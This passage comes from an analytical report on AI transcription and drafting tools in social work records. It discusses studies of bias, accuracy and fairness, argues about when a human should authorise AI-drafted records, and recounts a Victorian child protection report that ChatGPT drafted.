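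Rickman did not study what happened to anyone's care, and an assessor who meets the woman in person may correct the impression. The average differences are also smaller than the examples suggest. The texts were no longer than 500 words, and both 2024 models were small for their time and are now far behind the best available. The study does not show that any British council used a product built on Gemma. Its finding for Llama 3 is also limited evidence that the model is unbiased, because Rickman cites other work that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised material from Wikipedia. The study is most useful to someone buying a tool, since it shows that two models of similar age and size can behave very differently on the same records.

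More recent publications do little to update the result. The 2025 review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* covered 16 studies that looked for gender bias. Nearly all found it, but they tested many different tasks. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2026) had three specialists rate GPT-4o's answers to questions designed to expose bias. The paper appeared in June 2026, but it tested the model as it stood in July 2024, and the task was answering questions, not summarising records. Rickman's code is public, so a supplier could run the same test on its current model and publish the result.

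### Looking for progress in long case files

The errors described so far arise when software summarises a conversation or a short text. Councils also use language models to search existing files, and a mistake in the search can mislead a worker even when every note in the file is accurate. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that was worried about keeping some families in the system for too long. They wanted to know whether language models could track a family's progress towards the goals in its service plan.

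The agency supplied 52,748 case notes on 720 families. The researchers used BERTopic, a program that groups passages with similar meanings, to find the main themes. They then chose 100 cases of varying length and asked Llama 3.1 whether each note showed work on an activity in the plan. They ran the model on a local computer to protect privacy. One researcher read all 6,031 notes and answered the same question, consulting two colleagues from the agency on unclear notes.

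Cohen's kappa measures how far the model's and the researcher's answers agreed beyond chance. The formula is κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. In cases that lasted less than five months, the model and the researcher agreed on 80 per cent of notes, against about 50 per cent expected by chance, giving a kappa of 0.60. In cases of roughly eight to thirteen months, they agreed on 73 per cent and kappa fell to 0.40. It was 0.47 in the longest cases.

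Most of the decline came from false positives. In the eight-to-thirteen-month group, the model labelled as relevant 47 per cent of the notes that the researcher thought irrelevant. A manager relying on those labels could believe that a stalled plan was moving forward. The model also missed about 14 per cent of the relevant notes, whatever the length of the case. For example, it did not connect a hospital's initials and a "Form 1" with a goal about mental health treatment.

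Some of these errors should be fixable. The researchers had removed people's names, so the model often couldn't tell whether the right parent had done something, and newer models would probably recognise more of the jargon. Other disagreements were about social work itself. One plan told the agency to get two separated parents to use a mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly mediated between them instead. The agency's own staff could see arguments for and against counting that as progress, so there was no single correct answer for a better model to give.

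The models were more useful for tracing themes. They showed how, in the longest cases, new problems such as substance abuse or criminal charges gradually displaced the goals in the original plan. That could help a supervisor notice that a plan is out of date. The evidence for this success is weaker than for the failure because the researchers only spot-checked the theme labels.

### Whether people's own notes are any better

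Social workers' own notes are also selective and sometimes wrong. Morgan admitted in the webinar that his notes became shorter and said less about people's lives as he gained experience and had less time. Parker accepts that the tools, used responsibly, may produce records as good as or better than a stretched social worker's own. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* points out that existing medical records are also error-prone and that omissions are particularly common. Without a figure for handwritten notes, an 18 per cent omission rate can't show whether the software made the records worse.

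*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* made this comparison on a small scale in health care, scoring 18 pairs of notes from the same outpatient appointments, one by the clinician and one by the AI. The AI notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes scored higher for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94 out of 5) and slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83), though the accuracy gap is only three points in total across the 18 pairs and could easily be chance. *For the record*, a September 2026 review of the technology in dentistry and wider health care, also finds that AI notes score well for organisation and thoroughness. But a tool that improves the average record can still produce a few dangerous ones, and the review warns of omissions and hallucinations serious enough to change a patient's treatment.

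A quality score also depends on what the assessors compare the notes with. The University of Oxford has planned a study in which groups of GPs and patients review recordings of appointments and compare them with the doctor's notes and the AI summary. The same method would suit home visits. The recording could show what the social worker and the software had each left out, although it would not capture anything that nobody said aloud.

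The objection is weaker against Rickman's findings on gender, but he didn't compare the models with people either. Social workers wrote the original texts and may have described men and women differently. Swapping the genders removes that difference from the test, so the results show how much bias Gemma added but not how much was already there. To find out whether models or people are more biased, someone would have to ask social workers to summarise the same pairs of texts.

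## The argument that a human should authorise every record

The case for having a person approve what an AI tool writes doesn't require the tool to be worse than a social worker. It has five premises:

1. Care records shape later decisions and people's rights.
2. AI drafts contain errors that the tool does not flag.
3. Someone who was present, or who knows the case, can find and correct those errors.
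4. A formal record needs an author who can explain it and answer questions about it.
5. Councils and care providers owe people a process that they can regard as fair.

The conclusion is that a named person should review and authorise every AI-drafted record before it goes into the file. Premises 1 to 3 form a single argument about preventing harm, which fails if any of them is false. Premises 4 and 5 would still be reasons for human authorisation if the software never made a mistake.

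### What depends on a record

Records affect decisions while a case is open, since a sentence in a visit note can end up in front of a judge. They also matter to people long afterwards. Mairi-Anne MacDonald, a deputy director at Research in Practice, says in the organisation's recorded panel discussion *Using Generative AI in case recording* (2025) that a case record is meant both to account for the worker's dealings with a family and to give the child a record of their own experience.

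Jim Goddard, chair of the Care Leavers Association, called reading his childhood files "one of the most important experiences of my life" in *People trying to access their own care records are being let down* (2025), from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Another person, quoted in the ICO's *Information Commissioner calls for organisations to create better records together*, said their files "should have contained evidence of what happened to me".

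An entry that looks trivial to a council may matter to the child. A line recording that a foster carer took her to the seaside on her seventh birthday doesn't affect any decision, yet at 40 it may be her only evidence of that day. If the software has recorded her brother's name instead of hers, she loses that evidence. The objection to checking every entry is that most never affect anyone. A long-running case can produce hundreds of notes of unanswered calls and rearranged visits, and checking them all takes time from the few entries that matter.

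This reply only covers entries about a person. Nobody's rights or memories depend on the minutes of a meeting about parking permits.

### Errors that come without a warning

Over 15 months, 24 care workers and 19 residents in Austrian nursing homes helped develop a tool that writes care notes from recordings of their conversations. The final phase used 40 recordings of real care. *Developing an LLM-based documentation support system with care workers* (Koeszegi, 2026) reports that all the summaries contained useful information, but that they also included inaccurate or irrelevant content and incorrect inferences. Such a tool might turn a resident's joke that she could eat a horse into a note that her appetite has improved, and the night staff would have no reason to doubt it.

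Mark Peterson, head of data and insight at North Yorkshire, made the best objection to treating AI drafts as a special case when he told the Research in Practice panel that "people are also not 100 percent right". Social Care Wales' *AI Guide for the social care sector in Wales* makes a similar point and adds that transcribing an interview may capture information that a worker's own notes would miss. A social worker can usually file an ordinary case note without anyone countersigning it. If an AI draft is just as good, it seems odd to require a signature only for the AI draft.

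A worker who writes a note has already done most of what authorisation requires. They have decided, sentence by sentence, what happened and how to put it, and they know where they were unsure. MacDonald accepts that a worker also "translates" what people say when writing it down, but argues that the worker has an ethical framework for doing so. An AI draft reaches the file without this judgement unless somebody applies it after the draft is produced. The rule therefore requires for AI drafts what workers' own notes already have, and it would apply even if the average AI draft were slightly more accurate.

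The argument depends on there being errors worth finding. Suppose a future tool made a serious mistake in one draft out of 10,000. A social worker who read five drafts a day, 220 days a year, would find one about every nine years, so it would be hard to justify the reading as a way of preventing harm. Suppliers could also weaken the argument by making tools that mark doubtful words or link each sentence to the moment in the recording that supports it. Links would help much less with omissions, because a missing sentence can't carry a link.

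### What the person in the room knows

The social worker who visited the 82-year-old woman knows that the woman glanced at her son before answering, and may remember the remark about toast. That information isn't available to the software or the manager. A colleague who knows the family but missed the visit would notice that the draft attributes her sister's diagnosis to her, but couldn't tell whether she said on Tuesday that she had stopped cooking.

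The evidence is mixed on whether workers catch the errors. Oliver Bruff of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the CELCIS webinar that some social workers check drafts line by line and save no time, while others spend two minutes looking for glaring errors and then paste the text in.

Even a reviewer with unlimited time would miss some errors, which is a more basic problem for the premise. The gender bias in the LSE study, for example, showed up only across thousands of paired summaries. A worker who doesn't speak the client's language can't tell that the interpreter left something out. Workers also forget what was said, and the recording may no longer be available to check. Camden Council's *Adult social care use of Beam Magic Notes* states that Beam deletes recordings after one month.

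The premise holds if it claims only that the person who was present is the best available check on what happened at that visit. Councils then need another check for patterns across many records, such as an audit that compares summaries about men with summaries about women. It also follows that the person who was there should authorise the record soon afterwards. Dumfries and Galloway asks first-line managers to make sure that records are personal to the child or family and don't look AI-generated. That is a sensible extra check, but a manager looking for these qualities could easily approve a warm, well-written note of something that never happened.

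### An author who can answer questions

In a family court, a barrister might ask a social worker why her statement describes the mother as "hostile". If she chose the word, she can describe the slammed door and the shouting, and the mother's lawyer can suggest that anyone would shout in that situation. If the word came from an AI draft that she skimmed, she can only say that it seemed about right. The court can't usefully question the software about it.

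MacDonald told the panel that a social worker who takes a partly AI-written report to court is responsible for it and can't blame the AI for a mistake. In *As AI Moves Into Therapy, Social Workers are Racing to Set Limits*, Lloyd (2026) observes that a chatbot is not accountable to a licensing board, a code of ethics or a supervisor. Lloyd was writing about therapy in the United States, but the same is true of an AI scribe in Camden.

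A sceptic could answer that many trustworthy records have no author. Courts accept bank statements and CCTV footage, and if someone disputes them, the bank or the camera's owner can explain how the system works. A council could explain its AI scribe in the same way. Requiring a signature might even make things worse, because people could blame the signatory, who knows no more about the disputed sentence than they do.

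The comparison with a bank statement works for records that only measure something. Much of a care record interprets people, and an explanation of how a language model produces text wouldn't tell the mother why the council thinks she is hostile, so somebody has to be able to give the reasons. This premise supports having an author who has thought about the content, but the sceptic is right that a signature from someone who hasn't read the draft doesn't provide one. Peterson said his council prefers "human in the lead" to "human in the loop" because the usual phrase makes people sound like part of the machine.

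Some records require more thought from their author than others. In *Artificial intelligence: implications for social work writing*, an Open University article, Ferguson and Leedham (2026) argue that social workers work out their thinking through writing and exercise power through their choice of words and emphasis. If they are right, a worker who checks an AI-written analysis for factual accuracy may be unable to defend it, because she never worked through the alternatives.

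### What carers regarded as fair

The evidence for the fairness premise comes mainly from one experiment. Meers and colleagues recruited 1,127 carers in England through Prolific, an online survey panel, and excluded 25 who failed an attention check. Of the remaining 1,102, about half cared for someone who had received a needs assessment and a tenth had received one themselves. The researchers didn't claim that the sample was representative.

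Everyone read about Alex, who has a chronic health condition and mobility problems and has asked the council for support. A social worker visits Alex at home for about an hour, and Alex, already nervous, becomes tearful. The researchers then randomly varied how the worker made the record:

- In the human notes version, which 358 people read, the worker typed notes throughout the conversation, reviewed them afterwards and used them to decide on Alex's needs.
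- In the reviewed AI version (378 people), software recorded the conversation and produced a summary. The worker reviewed it "to ensure it accurately reflected what was discussed", corrected it where necessary and then used it to decide.
- In the unreviewed AI version (366 people), the worker downloaded the summary without checking it against the recording and used it to decide.

Participants rated nine aspects of fairness. The table gives net agreement, the percentage who agreed with a statement minus the percentage who disagreed. The last column is based on significance tests of the average ratings.

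| The process... | Human notes | AI notes, reviewed | AI notes, unreviewed | Did reviewed AI notes match human notes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed Alex to express themselves | 72.7% | 64.5% | 52.0% | Yes |
| Gave enough information for a fair decision | 38.6% | 42.9% | −14.2% | Yes |
| Respected privacy and confidentiality | 52.5% | 15.3% | −2.8% | No, lower |
| Treated Alex as a person rather than a case | 52.8% | 27.3% | −17.2% | No, lower |
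| Was designed to fully understand Alex's situation | 56.8% | 44.7% | −4.1% | Yes |
| Gave Alex enough control | 18.1% | 5.6% | −43.7% | Yes |
| Collected only the minimum necessary information | 18.4% | 8.5% | 15.0% | No, lower |
| Was transparent | 35.4% | 41.1% | −20.0% | Yes |
| Was impartial | 48.8% | 45.0% | 10.7% | Yes |

Reviewed AI notes did about as well as human notes on six measures. (The article's text gives the number as five but lists six.) Reviewed AI notes scored higher on information and transparency, but the differences are too small to show that people preferred them. Without review, ratings fell significantly on everything except data collection. The largest effect was on whether people thought the process treated Alex as a person, where the version they read accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in their answers.

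Review did not fully restore that rating. Net agreement was 70 points lower for unreviewed AI notes than for human notes, and review recovered about 45 of those points. On privacy, the gap was 55 points and review recovered only 18. This is probably because review happens after the meeting, so it can correct a summary but can't undo the recording of a tearful conversation. Some participants also disliked the idea of an outside company's app having the person's voice and answers. A council that wants to address these concerns has to ask for permission and offer a real alternative before the visit.

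The experiment has important limits as evidence for human authorisation. It measured how fair a fictional process seemed, and it described the reviewer as careful. No version described a worker who glanced at the summary for two minutes, as some real social workers do. No version described a worker who wrote careless notes by hand either, so part of the fall in perceived fairness in the unreviewed version may reflect dislike of a careless worker, regardless of the technology.

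The premise is about a process that people can regard as fair when they know how it works. This answers the cynical objection that a council could get most of the benefit by announcing that a social worker carefully checks every summary, whether or not anyone does. The participants who learned that nobody had checked the summary mostly thought the process gave too little information for a fair decision, and a family that discovered this about its own file would probably feel cheated. A council that promises review to gain people's trust therefore has a stronger duty to carry it out.

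Many participants also wanted Alex to be a second reviewer. They asked whether Alex would get a copy of the summary and be able to correct it. Alex is well placed to do this, since they were present and know what they meant. The ICO's *Creating care records* (2025) suggests labelling parts of a child's file to show whether the young person wrote them, helped to write them or knows what is in them.

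Sending the draft to the person it describes could not replace the worker's authorisation in every case. At Social Work England's roundtable in May, participants worried that people receiving support would have even less power relative to their social workers if AI misrepresented them. Someone who depends on the council for care may not feel able to tell it that its record is wrong. A woman with dementia may not remember the conversation, and a son who opens her post may read the summary before she does. For most adults, though, sending the draft would cost little and probably catch errors that the worker missed.

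### Four records that test the word "every"

The premises don't apply equally to everything that goes into a file:

| Record | Affects decisions or rights? | Can be wrong without warning? | Can the usual reviewer find the error? | Needs an author? | Would people expect a human check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic sensor entry in a care home log | Sometimes | Yes | Rarely | No, but someone must be able to explain the device | Of conclusions based on it |
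| Transcript of a routine team meeting | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Only for any decisions it contains | Rarely |
| Translated letter | Often | Yes | Only if they read both languages | Yes | Yes |
| Assessment of need | Yes | Yes | Often, but not a pattern across many records | Yes | Yes |

#### A sensor entry

A care home log might contain the line "02:14, movement detected, room 7", recorded automatically by a sensor. If the home has 40 residents, each with a sensor that makes 12 entries a night, a rule that someone must approve every entry would require 480 approvals. At 15 seconds each, they would take a night worker two hours. The worker would gain almost nothing from this, because no staff were in room 7 at 02:14 to know whether the entry was right.

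These entries can still affect someone's care. Lacey reports that sensor data can show whether a person has too much or too little support, so a month of quiet nights could lead a council to cut a woman's night-time care. A person should write any conclusion that she needs less care, after considering whether she was sleeping well or lying awake and still. The raw entries need a label saying that a machine made them, and someone should test the sensor regularly.

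Some other automated entries in the same log are made with a caregiver present. The facial recognition tools described by the Department of Health and Social Care detect muscle movements that indicate pain. The caregiver records other signs, such as how the person moves, and the software calculates a pain score. The caregiver can see if the resident is wincing at sunlight rather than in pain. If the resident cannot speak, the caregiver could be the only person able to correct the score before it affects the resident's medication.

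The department's *Digital social care records* (2026) lists voice-to-text notes and alerts among the features that providers' systems may already have. A worker's dictated note about breakfast and a sensor's entry about movement can therefore appear in the same record, and a single rule for the whole log would suit one of them badly.

#### A meeting transcript

The argument mostly fails for a routine team meeting about rotas and training, because little depends on the record. Anyone who attended can correct a mistake if it ever matters, so approving the full transcript would not be worth the time.

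Checking the transcript becomes more important if the team starts discussing a particular child. The part about her may later go into her file, and whoever puts it there should check it first. Lacey's contributors also thought that transcripts could help to settle disputes about what people said. A transcript used this way needs to be accurate, but reviewers should not tidy the text. A transcript that someone has edited without saying so is worse evidence than one with a few obvious mishearings, so corrections should be visible alongside the original.

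#### A translated letter

Suppose a social worker uses AI to translate a letter to a mother who reads only Polish. The letter explains when a child protection conference will take place and what the council may do next, so a mistake could have serious consequences, and it could go unnoticed. The social worker knows what she meant but can't read the Polish, so she can authorise only the English version.

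Her signature on a translation she can't read would do more harm than good if it made people think somebody had checked it. The reviewer has to be a person who reads both languages. If the council can't find one in time, it could send the English original with the translation, explain that software translated it, and have an interpreter phone the mother to go through the date and what she has to do. That would protect the mother better than the signature would.

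#### An assessment of need

An assessment satisfies all five premises, although a reviewer still can't see bias that appears only across many assessments. Assessments are also where AI drafting is hardest to separate from deciding. In *AI transcription in social work records*, a comment on the Ada Lovelace Institute's study, the law firm Browne Jacobson is concerned by findings that people had used AI uncritically to complete parts of care plans. The firm thinks AI may have directly helped form at least the fine detail of decisions, when the tools were designed only to transcribe the evidence. The worker should therefore confirm that a draft assessment matches the conversation and also be able to say why this level of need follows from it.

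### A universal rule or a graded one

Some organisations already have a universal rule. Stephen Morgan told the CELCIS webinar that in Dumfries and Galloway "every single note must be edited" and that staff must take responsibility for the result. The Government Digital Service's *Using AI ethically and sustainably*, a draft page for civil servants, tells them to review all AI content and be ready to explain any decision they make with it.

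A universal rule is easy to teach and audit, and it doesn't allow a tired worker to save time by deciding that a difficult note is routine. But taken literally, a rule that staff must edit every note requires them to change even a perfect draft, and they could comply by making a trivial change. Morgan presumably meant that staff must check each note and take responsibility for it.

A graded rule puts the effort where it is likely to do most good. As a rough guide, reviewing a draft prevents more harm than it costs if

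e × d × r × H > c

where e is the chance that the draft contains a serious error, d is the chance that the reviewer would find it, r is the chance that somebody would otherwise rely on it, H is the harm that would follow, and c is the cost of the review. Measuring harm in hours of someone's time is crude, but it shows how much the answer can vary. Take e as 5 per cent, close to the share of drafts with a potentially serious error in the Californian study of doctors' notes, and assume that the reviewer finds half of these errors. For an assessment, suppose that r is 80 per cent and H is 40 hours. Review then saves an average of 48 minutes per assessment. For a routine meeting, with r at 2 per cent and H at five hours, it saves nine seconds.

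Most proposals for grading concentrate on r and H, which together make up the stakes, but a rule also has to specify who can check each kind of record. A rule based only on stakes would put the translated letter near the top and send it to the social worker for careful review, although her chance of finding an error in the Polish is close to zero.

AI summaries of home visits need a review within days, even if most turn out not to matter. If a council waits until someone copies a summary into an assessment or a court statement, the recording may be gone and the worker may have left, so nobody can check it properly. Review of low-stakes sensor logs and transcripts can wait until then if the original data or recording still exists.

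Some organisations vary their rules with the stakes, banning AI tools where the stakes are highest. Bruff said that some councils don't allow AI transcription in statutory work, and that some police forces have banned it from meetings with social workers and children. A ban prevents AI errors, but it also removes AI's help where the paperwork may be heaviest. Lacey's contributors thought that withholding AI could lead staff to use it unsupervised.

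The premises support a rule somewhere between the two. Whenever a language model has worded an account of someone's life or needs, a named person who was there should review it, because a later check is much weaker. That person should spend longer on an assessment than on a note of a phone call. Machine readings and raw transcripts can go into a file without approval, if they are labelled as unapproved, until someone draws a conclusion from them. The labels would also help later readers. Bruff wants decision-makers to be able to identify AI-generated records more easily, and a judge would presumably give an unchecked transcript less weight than a note the social worker had reviewed.

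The rule that a human should authorise every record is defensible for most of what AI scribes produce, but not for every line in every system.

### A second AI as the checker

If human review is slow and uneven, a council could ask another AI to do it. The second model would receive the recording or transcript along with the draft, and list unsupported statements and remarks that the draft left out. It could check every record in seconds, and its checks would be as thorough at the end of the week as at the start. There seems to be little evidence so far on how well this works in social work, but some of its strengths and weaknesses are fairly predictable.

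Software could catch errors that a social worker can't. A model that can process Polish speech could compare what the mother said with what the interpreter said, if it has the audio. Software could also summarise the same records with the gender changed and compare the summaries, as Rickman did. No individual worker has time to do this.

The main weakness is that the two models may make the same mistake. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error and the checker finds 80 per cent of them, leaving ten faulty drafts. If 30 of the errors began with a mishearing in the transcript, and the checker is given only that transcript, it cannot find those 30. It catches 16 of the other 20, leaving 34 faulty drafts. This is a good reason to monitor the accuracy of transcripts as well as summaries, as Lacey's contributors suggest. Using a different company's model would help only if it worked from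 the audio and had different weaknesses.

A checker also can't detect what the recording missed. If the woman said she was managing well while the kitchen smelled of gas, the draft could match the transcript and still give the wrong impression of her home.

For translation, a simpler form of the same method is to have a second tool turn the Polish back into English. This would expose a wrong date, but it could miss a subtler mistake, such as a Polish sentence saying that the council has permission to apply for a court order when the social worker meant that it might apply. Both meanings can come back into English as "the council may apply", so the letter would appear correct.

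AI checking therefore strengthens one part of the argument about preventing harm and weakens another, because it can find errors, but each one it removes leaves fewer for a person to catch. It doesn't supply an author, since the barrister can't ask either model why the statement calls the mother hostile. Meers and colleagues didn't test whether people would accept an AI reviewer, but even the participants most enthusiastic about the tools wanted to keep a human involved. A council therefore shouldn't assume that telling people "our software checks our software" would reassure them.

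The most promising use of the checker is before the human review. It could show the social worker, for example, three doubtful sentences and one missing remark, with links to the recording, so that she could spend her few minutes on those. The risk is that she would read nothing else, assuming the software had checked the rest. A council could test for this by putting errors into practice drafts, leaving some unflagged, and counting how many of the unflagged ones its staff find.

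## Whether human review catches the errors

In a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues gave doctors AI drafts with known errors and counted how many errors the doctors corrected. In a simulation, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area each received 18 messages like those patients send through an online portal. Each message came with an AI-drafted reply that the doctor could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them: a misspelt medicine, outdated advice on Covid vaccination, a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one that treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug.

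At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed any given error, and only one doctor corrected all four. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the paper for clinicians, the doctors missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Yet 90 per cent said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75 per cent thought the drafts were safe to use.

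Between 35 and 45 per cent of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65 per cent missed each error, at least four doctors in each case must have edited the draft but left the error in. A rule that staff must edit every note, like the one in Dumfries and Galloway, therefore can't guarantee that they find the errors.

The experiment was small, and the doctors may have taken less care because no real patient could be harmed. They also had the child's symptoms in the message in front of them, whereas a social worker checking a note of a home visit may have to rely on memory alone. But the social worker was at the visit and knows things about the person that no message contains.

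### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it leaves out. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. Every doctor in Biro's experiment worked from a draft, so the experiment can't show how many would have made the same mistakes without one. An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review describes, comes closer to isolating the machine's influence.

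In that experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent when the suggestion was wrong.

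These percentages don't transfer directly to social work, because a case note contains dozens of statements rather than a single answer like a rating. The review suggests that fluent, assured language could make automation bias worse, but it found no study that had tested this directly.

Some reviewers do much better. *For the record* cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent, removing nearly nine in ten. Part of the difference is probably that speech recognition often produces sentences that make no sense, such as "she has a history of falls and geese", and readers notice them. Readers have no such cue when a sensible paragraph leaves something out.

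### Checking a draft and writing a note

A social worker who writes a note from scratch starts by recalling what the client told her, and may remember, for example, a remark about living on toast. When she checks a draft instead, she asks whether each sentence is right, and she can approve them all without remembering that remark. To catch omissions, she has to recall the conversation before she reads the draft, which takes much of the effort that the tool was supposed to save.

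A draft can anchor a social worker's memory of a visit as well as her ratings of need. Once she has read that a woman "manages the stairs slowly", she may picture the visit that way and find that the sentence matches her memory. Psychologists have also found that people tend to remember words they produced themselves better than words they only read (the generation effect). If this applies to case notes, a worker who relies on drafts will remember her visits less well when she checks the drafts.

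Delay makes errors harder to catch. A social worker who makes three visits a day and checks the drafts on Friday afternoon has made 14 other visits since the first one on Monday. She may remember that the woman seemed frail and the son seemed anxious, but not whether the son or the neighbour did the shopping. She could settle it from the recording if she has time to find the right place.

Few social workers have that time. In a 2023 BASW survey of more than 1,200 social workers, cited by Research in Practice, about 65 per cent could not finish their work in their contracted hours. In BASW's smaller survey of how social workers spent their week, 32 per cent reported no time for reflective practice and another 42 per cent reported less than an hour. Someone this far behind could easily try to save time by skimming a draft that already looks finished.

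How much people check AI outputs also seems to be related to how much they trust AI. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed 126 staff at a Romanian hospital, of whom 56 used generative AI for clinical documents at least weekly. These users said they checked an average of 70 per cent of outputs line by line, and 64 per cent reported finding an error that could have affected a patient. Those who trusted AI more tended to check less, with a moderate correlation of −0.31. Trust may reduce checking, but people who rarely check also find few errors and so have little reason to lose trust. The 70 per cent figure is the users' own estimate and may be too high, because few professionals would want to admit to checking less than they should.

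### Whether writing is part of the judgement

Ferguson and Leedham hold that social workers think through writing. This implies that a worker who only edits may have no independent view to compare with the draft, which is a further problem beyond drafts being hard to check.

The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Gillon and Weaver's review for Iriss discusses "cognitive offloading", or letting a tool do thinking that people would otherwise do themselves. They describe the wider research on its effects as mixed, with particular concern about less experienced staff. One of the 16 justice social workers in their workshops predicted that a newer worker might use ChatGPT as "more of a crutch". But the workshops explored how practitioners thought the tool had affected them, and did not measure whether people who wrote an assessment understood the case better than people who edited one. A fairer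 test would randomly assign cases to writing or editing, and ask the workers a week later to explain their reasons and respond to a new fact.

The claim is also more convincing for some uses than others. Workshop participants liked that ChatGPT could turn bullet points into connected prose. A worker who has written "father minimises drinking; mother contradicts him; child goes quiet" has already selected and interpreted what she saw, so less of that work is left to the software. This looks like one of the safer ways to use a language model, as long as the prose keeps the meaning of the bullet points. But in Victoria, Australia, a worker who said they used ChatGPT partly for this purpose produced a court report that got the meaning badly wrong.

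### The doll in the Victorian court report

Around September 2023, a child protection worker in Victoria wrote a report to help the Children's Court decide what should happen to a young child in the longer term. The court had already removed the child from the parents under interim orders, and the parents faced charges of sexual offences, though not against the child. The state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), later concluded that the worker had used ChatGPT to draft the report. OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) is one of the most detailed public accounts of AI text getting through human review in social work.

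The report described how the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. It later presented the same doll as a strength of the family, because the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys". The worker told the department that they checked ChatGPT's output and edited it so that it was relevant and made sense. The team manager reviewed and signed off the report, and it went to the court. Both passages were in the same document, so the worker or the manager could have found the mistake without remembering a visit or replaying a recording.

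About a week later, on the day of another hearing, a lawyer for the department read the report and noticed the strange language and the weak assessment of risk. The department withdrew the report, submitted a new one, told the people affected and notified OVIC. The mistake did not change any decision about the child, but the report had understated the danger.

Two people had already approved the report, which is a reason not to rely on a second signature. If two reviewers each independently miss a third of errors, only one error in nine gets past both. But if they miss the same errors, perhaps because they both skim warm paragraphs about a family's strengths, the second reviewer catches almost nothing that the first missed. The lawyer may have caught the mistake by reading for a different purpose, with a hearing that day where someone could challenge the report.

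The department then reviewed 796 cases the worker's unit had handled over a year, and found signs of possible ChatGPT use in 100 of them. The reviewers sometimes disagreed with each other because they could not easily tell AI text from poor practice. One document described a family home with pizza boxes, a "musty odor" and overflowing "trash cans". The American vocabulary made the reviewers suspicious, but no reader could tell from the text alone whether the worker had seen the pizza boxes or ChatGPT had added them. The reviewers found no other case in which the effect on the assessment of risk was as serious, and OVIC agreed after looking at nine examples.

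Nearly 900 of the department's employees, almost 13 per cent of its workforce, visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023, according to its logs. Ten of them replied when the department's chief information officer emailed them to ask how they used such tools.

In September 2024, OVIC ordered the department to ban child protection staff from using such tools for work. The department also had to block 15 named products, including ChatGPT, Copilot and Grammarly, until 5 November 2026. OVIC considered the risks in child protection too great to manage "by policy and guidance alone", but it allowed the department to request changes to the order if the technology or the department's controls improved. The department accepted that it had breached the state's rules on data quality and security, but called the episode an isolated incident. OVIC's *Use of publicly available Generative AI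 tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) still refers public bodies to the case.

Language models have improved a great deal since 2023, and a current one would be much less likely to describe that doll as a strength. But the worker and the manager missed a contradiction that any attentive reader could have found, and there is no reason to think people have become more attentive since.

### Two minutes or several hours

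According to Parker, some social workers interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute reported spending a few minutes checking, while others reported spending hours. Oliver Bruff told the CELCIS webinar that every supplier interviewed relied on a human in the loop, but that there was very little agreement about what the human should do.

The times are hard to compare without knowing the length of the documents. Most adults read about 250 words a minute, so two minutes is enough to read a one-page note once, but not to read a five-page assessment, let alone check it. *For the record* describes simulations in which clinicians took an average of four and a half minutes to edit each AI-drafted note of a medical appointment, which is usually much shorter than a home visit.

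Careful checking can also use up all the time the tool saves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between patients and their doctors. The researchers compared AI-drafted replies with real ones and concluded that doctors might spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves.

### How many errors remain

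A simple formula gives the number of errors that remain in the files after review:

errors left = notes × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

The detection rate is the share of errors that reviewers find and correct. Suppose a council's social workers file 2,000 AI-drafted notes a month and 5 per cent of the drafts contain one serious error, which makes 100 errors a month.

| Detection rate | Where the rate comes from | Errors left each month |
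|---|---|---|
| 88% | Roughly the result for speech-recognition notes | 12 |
| 50% | An assumption | 50 |
| 33% | Roughly the result for the doctors in Biro's experiment | 67 |

These figures are not a forecast, because nobody knows what share of errors social workers catch, but the range is wide enough to matter. In the bottom row of the table, the council adds about 800 serious errors a year to its files, all in records that a social worker has approved.

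The formula treats all errors as equally easy to find, but some are harder to find than others. Suppose 60 of the 100 errors are omissions and 40 are false statements, and reviewers correct a fifth of the omissions and four-fifths of the false statements. That leaves 48 omissions and 8 false statements, so omissions rise from 60 to 86 per cent of the errors. A manager who later samples the approved files and finds hardly any false statements could easily conclude that the records are in good order.

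Better software leaves fewer errors after review, but the reduction is probably smaller than the fall in the error rate suggests. Biro and colleagues thought that the doctors' vigilance might have fallen because most of the drafts were fine. If a new model halves the council's error rate, it produces 50 errors a month. If the social workers still find half of them, 25 remain. If they relax and find only a quarter, about 38 remain, which is still fewer than the 50 left in the files before. Even if they found none, the files would be no worse than before, so complacency is a poor reason to refuse a better tool.

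### The Swindon figures

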